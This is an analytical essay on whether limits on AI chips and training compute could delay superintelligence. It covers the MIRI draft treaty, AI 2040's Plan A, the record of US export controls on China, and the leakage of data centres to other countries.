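*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains the most detailed draft of such limits, written as a treaty. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions.

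Under the draft, the coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards but would not cap their production. Its members would not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. Members could keep building data centres as long as inspectors could see what the chips were doing.

The provisions on existing chips are stricter. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a declared site. It would also have to update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

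Scher and colleagues then limit training by the number of operations it takes:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free of oversight |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions such as self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Prohibited above 10<sup>23</sup> |

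Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster permitted without monitoring, need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and would take about two years to reach the prohibited level. The 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could together reach that level in less than an hour. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the limit is below what developers had already used when the researchers wrote the draft.

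A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. The researchers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would produce as capable a model as 243 times that many operations would today. The researchers would therefore also ban research into better training methods, a step they call regrettable but necessary.

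They argue that hunting for old chips is worthwhile even though today's chips would make up only 9 percent of the total after two years of normal growth, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This seems right, since a secret project with enough chips for a dangerous training run could carry it out however many chips the rest of the world had.

Another objection is that the plan is too lenient, because a country that leaves the agreement still has its chips and could start a large training run immediately. The researchers accept this risk to keep existing AI services running, but they note that if governments dismantled the chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

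In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (April 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that governments should get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

Removing existing chips would take effect faster than capping production, and would cause more delay per chip than the level cuts considered earlier. If compute can't grow back, only better methods can make up the loss. Destroying half the installed base therefore adds about 7 months to the delay from a production halt, and destroying 90 percent adds 1.8 years. These additions are the same whether the milestone is one year away or ten.

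### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario about what the group thinks governments should do. The group calls this policy Plan A. In its baseline, superintelligence arrives in 2030, and under Plan A it arrives in 2040. The plan's chip provisions resemble those of the MIRI draft. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains them in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

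- The United States and China tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors.
- They trace the chips that already exist, mostly through sales records and the power consumption of data centres.
- They move all these chips to licensed data centres that the other country may audit.

In a second essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander adds that the chips would eventually carry software that lets either country stop them at any time.

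Plan A also sets a generous cap on production through cap-and-trade, in which a government issues a fixed number of permits that companies buy and sell. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes the rule that production of compute and robots may grow no more than fourfold a year. The US cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, around 100 times what the whole world will probably have bought by the end of 2026. The permits limit production only because, in the scenario, AI and robots build factories at an unprecedented pace. Rodriguez and Cox describe the permits as a way to hold growth to one doubling a year.

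The scenario's ten years of delay come from a ceiling on how capable new models may be, which the two governments raise together, rather than from a shortage of chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, cites the plan's own projections, in which the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If today's growth of 3.3-fold a year continued from 2030, compute would grow only 36-fold in the first three years. By 2040, Plan A would leave the world with about 93 percent less compute than that trend, but the delay has to begin long before then.

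The planners prefer to make progress by adding chips rather than improving algorithms, because algorithms are harder to control and can spread to secret projects. They also expect larger models that reason in readable text to be safer than smaller ones that don't. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks building more data centres makes sense only if rapid scaling has large benefits, inspectors can reliably tell what the chips are doing, and each country can reliably destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapses.

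Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of banning new compute and new chip factories at first and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. One argument for starting with a ban is that it is easier to reverse, since governments can later permit more chips, whereas reversing a build-out would mean destroying valuable data centres. A real production cap fits this approach much better than it fits Plan A.

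### Could governments enforce the limits?

Both groups rely mainly on AI data centres being hard to hide. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* points out that each chip uses about as much power as an American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the buildings, the power lines and the heat. Burying the site in a mountain doesn't help much, because if diesel generators powered 200,000 chips there, about 20 tank trucks would have to deliver fuel every day.

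Scher and colleagues also point to precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great powers to scrap warships they had already built, and a 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a numerical threshold much like a limit on training operations. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but accepts inspections through a separate arrangement. The researchers caution that such precedents show a measure is possible, not that it would work for AI.

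It is less clear how much a cheater could achieve with hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. One of the plan's defenders, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, said a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement. In the team's model, such a project has about a 10 percent chance of reaching AI that beats top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

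The simple formula is less reassuring. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, a secret project makes up a factor of 30 in 2.7 years. If ideas get harder to find and the number of experiments can't grow, making up the same factor takes about 7 years with β at one half and 23 years with β at one. So the claim that the world would have more than a decade depends on the same unmeasured exponent as the effect of a freeze. Plan A also requires companies to publish their algorithms, which would help any secret project.

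### Costs for everyone else

The simplest objection is that AI chips do useful work. Alexander expects Plan A's licensing and inspections to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by roughly 30 percent each year. He compares the rules to those for controlled drugs such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must also register and admit inspectors. He estimates that chip companies, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, would be among the most regulated 5 percent.

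This reply works for licensing but not for a strict production cap. A cap that halves purchases can double the price of chips, and a halt would raise the price of existing chips beyond what most users would pay. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and mean giving up some beneficial AI. Other kinds of chips would be less affected. Factories could keep making phone and laptop processors, because inspectors can distinguish AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits.

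Some critics also called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers that the US government introduced several intrusive chip rules in January 2026 with hardly any protest. These rules require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, certify the physical security of those customers' own clients, and have an outside laboratory test the chips. He concedes that Plan A's ban on new models with downloadable weights is a real loss of freedom.

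### Would governments agree?

Political feasibility is the weakest part of both plans, as both groups largely admit. Scher and colleagues write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as concern grows. AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

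Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a plan can be easy to verify and still impossible to negotiate. Plan A puts American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival power can easily destroy them. Friedman complains that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient land rather than sovereign states. He adds that vulnerable sites could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis.

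Mowshowitz replies to such doubts that many agreements look hopeless until circumstances change. Before the pandemic, few people would have thought months of lockdown politically possible. The lockdowns show that governments sometimes take drastic steps, but they give no reason to expect a cap on chip production. They also suggest that a cap would come only after a serious scare, when the milestone may be close and the cap would have little time to work.

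Governments that wanted a cap would still have to decide how to divide it among countries. Under Plan A's assumptions, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI compute before the agreement, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent, according to Forethought. If every country's output is frozen, China stays far behind, which some commentators think it would never accept. Plan A instead moves towards 35 percent for the United States and 20 percent for China by 2040. That gives China a reason to sign, but the United States would have to give up most of its lead. The plan's cap on robots would also have to be divided. *Plan A by AI 2040* says there is no obvious formula for balancing Chinese and American interests there, and predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

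## What export limits have cost China in compute and time

The US restrictions on AI chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, are the only large limit on AI chips with several years of results. China now has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best models trail the American ones by only about seven months. But the controls are a flawed experiment because nobody can observe a China without them, the rules changed almost every year, and Chinese developers could learn from American rivals who weren't subject to the limits.

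### The rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department tightened and widened its original rules in October 2023, and Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply, including the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when the department began to require a licence for it. These chips added only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, so buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, more than twice the price of an H100. This comparison somewhat overstates their loss, because the H20 has fast memory, which matters more than peak speed for running finished models.

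In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending the limits to most of the world. Close allies could still buy freely, but each country in a middle tier, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, faced a cap on its imports. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at roughly 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027. The caps limited where chips could go but not how many could be made in total. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well the caps would have worked.

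US policy towards China then changed direction several times. City Journal reports that the administration allowed H20 sales again after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. China's government responded by restricting H20 imports. In January 2026 the United States opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200, subject to the 25 percent charge, customer checks and laboratory tests. But since 31 May 2026, according to the venture investor Wing, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have also needed licences to buy chips.

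In late 2026, Chinese companies can legally buy some good American chips, but hardly any do. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reported in September that they were avoiding American chips even where licences existed, which fits Nvidia's forecast of zero data-centre sales to China. Some of China's chip shortage since mid-2025 has therefore been Beijing's own choice.

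### China's share of the world's compute

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had fallen over time and was smaller than any single top American cloud company's. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI made its own estimates for both years.

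| Period | Earlier median estimate | Epoch AI's median | Epoch AI's median in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 chips (CNAS) | 169,000 chips | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 chips (Zakaria) | 280,000 chips | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 chips (Zakaria) | 466,000 chips | 663,000 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled part of its calculation on the CNAS method. The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the true total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

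By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provide about a third of all the compute in China, so smuggling increased the country's supply by about half. Under the simple formula, that increase is worth two months of progress. The smuggled chips are only about 3 percent of the world's total.

Chinese companies can also rent compute in other countries, which US rules generally permit. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about half of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. Both figures are unreliable because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

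Different ways of counting give different shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses a count from customs records, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include cloud computing.

| What the estimate counts | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 8 to 9% |
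| All chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | about 10% |
| All compute that Chinese users can reach, including rented chips | about 12% (2.8 million H100-equivalents) |

The customs count gives the United States 72 percent, about seven times China's share. Other estimates of the ratio run from five to nine.

Chips are clearly what China lacks. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked over 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centres of all kinds, against 56 gigawatts in the United States. China has more than 40 percent of America's data-centre capacity but only about a seventh of its AI compute.

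### Huawei's output

Domestic chips have replaced some of the missing imports. Huawei, which designs most of them, made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's expected output is 5.9 million. The gap in compute is much wider because Huawei's chips are slower. Its expected output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

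Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects Huawei to produce 1 to 2 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026. Huawei's output is growing quickly, but the Council on Foreign Relations expects it to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027.

The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will have slower memory, and 510,000, about a third, will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's compute through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times China's own supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's compute.

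Measured against Nvidia's H100, Huawei's chips have got worse. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, counts as about 0.76 of an H100, while its successor, the Ascend 950, counts as about half. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors inside the 910C. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and probably chose smaller processors because SMIC's large ones too often have defects. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

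The 950 does better on price. If a 950 costs $20,000, Nvidia's B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much peak speed per dollar but roughly the same memory bandwidth. A Chinese company that mostly runs models for customers may therefore lose much less from using Huawei chips than one that trains large models.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably installed.

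The researchers concluded that Horinger was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. The 90 percent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the highest figure is only an eighth of Colossus 2's total. The researchers found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

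The world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's Horinger site reached that size two years later, in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but the world's largest data centre had already passed that size by February 2025. On this measure, China's lag would grow from two years to about three.

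The comparison exaggerates China's disadvantage if Chinese developers train on several sites at once or rent chips abroad. It also compares a site full of Chinese-made chips with one full of American chips, but Chinese developers still own many Nvidia chips.

### How far Chinese models trail

Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, judging by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months.

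A small gap in performance between American and Chinese models can represent a long time. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. In December 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, only 5 percent below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but it was still below OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April and scored 146.8.

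The lag may have shortened since. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In Moonshot's own comparison, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers can choose which benchmarks to publish, so this is weak evidence of parity.

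Epoch AI provides better evidence. It found that the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the leading downloadable models are Chinese, but Epoch AI did not separate them by country. There is no sign yet that the lag has grown since legal chip sales to China nearly ended in 2025.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap

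China is two years behind in the size of its data centres but only about seven months behind in its models, partly because a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its reasoning model R1, which a few thousand H100s could perform in two months. Those chips would make up around 0.2 percent of the compute in China.

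By a rough calculation, the controls start to hurt on training runs larger than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, Horinger could perform that run in about a month if it took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate. The run behind xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would take about eight months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any one training run. A shortage mostly means fewer experiments, fewer customers and fewer laboratories that can train a large model.

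The United States also divides its compute among more companies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at nine to one nationally but only about 3.5 to one between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. Parrack calculates that the 3.5-to-one advantage makes research in the American laboratory about 1.9 times as fast, which implies a research elasticity of about one half, the value Gan uses.

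Chinese developers have also trained efficiently. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index in January 2025. xAI's Grok 3, announced a month later, scored 138.7 and used nearly 90 times as much compute. Ten months after R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 with 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, only slightly more than R1.

This fits the view that algorithms improve when chips are scarce, but Chinese developers were not the only efficient ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 in August 2025 with 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Comparing R1 with Grok 3 makes Chinese methods look better than they were, because Grok 3 seems to have used a lot of compute for its score.

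Some of the gain also came from American models. Besides distilling these models and copying methods, developers can run fewer experiments when they already know that an approach works. Kimi K3 intensified the dispute over this in Washington, where *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) was among the calls for limits. No one has measured how many months learning from American models saves.

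The formula for a level cut gives a rough idea of the delay to expect. Suppose physical compute grows 3.3-fold a year. Chinese developers' methods could improve at the general rate of 3.5-fold a year, or at the 60-fold rate MIRI found for matching models that already exist.

| American compute advantage | Expected lag at 3.5-fold progress | Expected lag at 60-fold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 (leading laboratories) | 6 months | 3 months |
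| 7 to 1 (countries, customs count) | 10 months | 4 months |
| 9 to 1 (countries, Parrack) | 11 months | 5 months |

The observed average lag of seven months lies inside this range. This mildly supports the formula, because a severalfold loss of compute went with a lag of months rather than years. We can't tell from it whether Chinese developers kept up through their own research or by copying. Their own research could explain the whole result if the laboratory ratio is the right one, but they must have had some help if the national ratio is right.

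Under a worldwide limit, laboratories would have no better-supplied competitor to copy, so the same cut would probably cause a longer delay than it has in China.

### How much of the lag comes from the controls

China would have less AI compute than the United States even without export controls, because its companies spend less. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites public reports that American companies spent around four times as much as Chinese ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, the two factors give American companies 6.4 times as much compute. On the logarithmic scale that determines delays, the higher price accounts for a quarter of the gap and lower spending for the rest.

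If the controls only raised the price of chips, they delayed Chinese developers by about 2.3 months under the simple formula, or by 4.7 months if progress depends on physical compute alone. With copying at the 60-fold rate, the delay falls to about one month.

The controls probably also reduced spending, since a company without good chips has less to sell. Brookings attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. If the controls also halved Chinese spending, the total delay would be 5.7 months under the simple formula. No source establishes how much spending the controls prevented, and weak demand for paid AI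 products may have reduced it more.

A scenario from the Council on Foreign Relations provides a separate check. If the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, that would exceed everything China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the shipment would roughly double the 2.9 million H100-equivalents that China would otherwise have by the end of the year. Under the simple formula, withholding that many chips delays China by about 3.5 months.

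So the controls explain perhaps two to five months of the lag, and the lower part of that range has more direct support. The price estimate dates from a period when China could still buy many Nvidia chips. A company that has to rely entirely on Huawei pays about 3.4 times as much for the same peak speed, which would delay it by six months, so the effect may grow as older Nvidia chips become obsolete.

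Loopholes also made the export limits a weaker test of how much regulation can delay AI. RAND complains that officials took months to act on warnings, while China kept receiving chips suited to running models. Epoch AI estimates that China legally received about one million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, several times the number smuggled in. A stricter policy from the start would presumably have delayed China more.

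### Did the controls build up China's chip industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave China a reason to make its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how Huawei, cut off from the best factories but helped by official pressure to buy Chinese, began to combine many weaker chips into large, tightly connected systems. One links 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72. Huawei also overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI compute in China because official Nvidia sales had paused, so the controls were partly responsible.

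Chinese companies also report progress on domestic hardware. In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, one of Huawei's executives claims that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American limits. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia. That order shows demand for Huawei's products, but it amounts to only about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

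Other evidence suggests that the industry's growth has not made up for the lost imports. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware, though the firm also credits Chinese companies with clever adaptations. In January 2026, Chinese AI leaders played down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

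The critics' argument also assumes that more Nvidia sales would weaken China's efforts to build its own chip industry. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) replies that controls on chipmaking machines, rather than a lack of demand, limit Chinese output. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so letting Nvidia back in would add to China's supply without slowing Huawei much. The memory shortage supports this reply, as does Beijing's decision to restrict H20 imports, which suggests that the government would have favoured domestic chips anyway.

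Both sides can be right about different controls. Limits on chip sales gave Huawei customers, but limits on chipmaking machines and memory kept it from making enough chips for them. The second effect has been stronger so far, since Huawei's output in 2026 is less than a third of the three million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations considered. A tax or cap only on finished chips would not restrict a rival's production this way, so it would encourage a rival industry more than the actual controls have.

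Export limits could hold China back less after 2030. Epoch AI expects China to lack its own advanced lithography machines until then, and Huawei plans to start stacking processor layers in its AI chips in 2030 to get around the problem. If either effort succeeds, China may eventually have more chips than it would have had without the controls. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argues that such limits might gain time but are no substitute for American investment. If China's chip industry catches up only in the 2030s, it will be too late to make up the time lost on a milestone due this decade.

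### Why the world frontier kept moving

The arrival date of transformative AI depends on the developer that builds it first. The leading developer has probably been American throughout the period of the export controls, so slowing Chinese laboratories by a few months would not delay that date. The controls reduced the compute available to China, the second-placed country, without limiting the growth of the leading developers.

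The export controls also did not reduce the global supply of chips by much, because when supply is short, other buyers take what Nvidia cannot sell to China. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is slower than in the surge of 2023, but the pace of data centre construction shows no sign that the controls left sellers with unsold chips. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

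The controls may have brought the frontier forward slightly. Suppose they kept a tenth of the world's AI chips from going to China, and American developers bought all of them. The American share would then be 72 percent instead of 62, giving those developers about 16 percent more compute. Under the simple formula, that would bring the frontier forward by roughly three weeks. The GAIN AI Act, proposed in the US Senate, would have made this shift explicit by giving American buyers first refusal on chips meant for China.

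Export limits may also slow American developers a little, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and have fewer chips to experiment on under the limits. Lost sales leave Nvidia with less money for new designs. Both effects look small compared with the growth in American spending.

Export limits could affect the frontier more if the United States also chose to slow its own developers. Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute would allow this. A leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could give up about 70 percent of its research compute and still do research as fast as that counterpart. Under the simple formula, a level cut of that size delays a milestone by about six months.

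Without the controls, the same laboratory would have less room to slow down before a Chinese rival overtook it. If Chinese developers' budgets bought 1.6 times as much compute, the ratio would fall from 3.5 to about 2.2, and the laboratory could slow down for less than four months, rather than six, without being overtaken. Parrack adds the condition that American laboratories must protect their models and methods. A rival that can steal or copy them can catch up while the American laboratory is holding back, however few chips the rival has.

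## Moving to countries without the tax or cap

A tax or cap applies only where a government enforces it, so developers can escape part of it by building data centres abroad. The part that escapes is called leakage. Suppose a restriction removes *R* units of compute in the countries that adopt it, and *L* units that would not otherwise exist appear elsewhere. Then

world loss of compute = *R* − *L*

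The ratio *L*/*R* is the leakage rate. A rate of zero means the world loses all the chips the restriction removed, and a rate of one means those chips have only moved to another country. The rate can exceed one if the new location is cheaper than the old one.

### One country acting alone

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters are in the United States. Suppose a country with 75 of the world's 100 units of compute halves its own, so *R* is 37.5. If half of that reappears abroad, *L* is 18.75 and the world keeps 81.25 units. The simple formula then gives a delay of one month, compared with 2.3 months if nothing had moved.

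If the country instead stops its compute from growing, its stock eventually becomes negligible compared with what it would have been. But other countries' compute keeps growing, so the world always has at least 25 percent of the compute it would have had under laissez-faire. The delay therefore levels off at 6.8 months, whereas the delay from a worldwide freeze grows every year.

| Leakage rate | World compute left if the country halves its own | Delay | World compute left, in the long run, if the country's compute stops growing | Longest delay |
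|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 2.3 months | 25% | 6.8 months |
| 25% | 72% | 1.6 months | 44% | 4.1 months |
| 50% | 81% | 1.0 month | 63% | 2.3 months |
| 80% | 93% | 0.4 months | 85% | 0.8 months |

The table assumes that whoever holds the chips abroad uses them as well as today's leaders do. That is reasonable if OpenAI trains its next model in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas. If the chips go to a foreign company that is well behind, the leading American developers are left with only half their compute, and the frontier is delayed by up to 3.4 months whatever the leakage rate. Leakage to followers therefore shortens the delay less than leakage to the leaders' own foreign sites. Governments are likely to worry more about leakage to followers, however, because in this example the rest of the world has as much compute as the restricting country once a third of the lost compute has moved.

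### What would make a developer move

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre and compared its value in ten countries over a twelve-year life. It is worth about $10 billion in the United States.

| Change | Loss of value for a US site |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
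| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on | $172 million |
| 5% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on | $43 million |

Delay is expensive because such a site earns nearly $200 million a month once full. The United States ranks second of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates. One extra year of delay drops it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. Servers cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

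A modest tariff would therefore move few projects, while a long wait for permits would move many. But the tariffs in the model are much smaller than a tax meant to slow AI. In both tariff cases, each percentage point added to the price buyers pay for servers costs the site about $14 million. If that holds at higher rates, a one-year delay costs as much as a 38 percent server tax that sellers pass on in full. Building in Germany takes 18 months longer than in the United States, but if other costs were equal, a developer would accept that delay once the American tax passed about 61 percent.

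A tax of 100 percent would cost the site $1.4 billion, which is enough to put the United States behind at least five of the other nine countries. A tax of 560 percent is one of the rates that could delay transformative AI by a year if every country charged it. It would cost the site about $8 billion, and hardly anyone would build a taxed site if an untaxed one was available.

The model relies mostly on public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust its trends more than its exact figures. The modeled site is large but too small for frontier training.

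Other governments are already trying to attract these projects. India offers data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as it would gain by opening a year earlier. Data centres can also serve customers in other countries, since the extra fraction of a second a distant server needs rarely matters for today's AI services. Laws that require companies to process some data locally restrict the choice of country more than this delay does.

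### How fast compute can move

Carnegie estimates that getting from project approval to the first running chips takes 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Planning and local permits come before that, and a site then needs about another year to reach full capacity. A developer that abandons an American project to build abroad will therefore have little computing capacity there before 2029. Leakage would affect a milestone due in 2027 or 2028 mostly through developers renting space in foreign data centres that already exist or are nearly finished.

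Electricity also limits the move. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts of data centres in 2028. At full power, they would use about 545 terawatt-hours a year, two-thirds of the electricity the Gulf states generated in 2023. Dutch data centres can wait up to ten years for a grid connection, and British ones five to seven. Developers can install their own gas turbines, but GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, is sold out through 2028. The Gulf is also a risky place to put expensive chips. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

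China is short of chips rather than land or power, so limits on American sites alone would add to China's compute only if they freed chips that China could then buy, smuggle or rent.

### Bitcoin miners leave China

In May and June 2021, China shut down its Bitcoin miners, who use specialised computers to compete for newly issued coins by solving numerical puzzles. According to researchers at the University of Cambridge, China had supplied a little under half of the world's mining power that spring. By July its visible share was about zero. The world total fell by roughly half from its May peak, then returned to its old level by the end of the year. Between April and August, the American share rose from about 17 to 35 percent, and Kazakhstan's more than doubled. By September, China's share was back above 20 percent, apparently because some miners were operating in secret.

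That suggests a leakage rate a little below one within about seven months. Mining had been growing before the ban, so when global mining returned to its May level, it was still below where it would have been without the ban.

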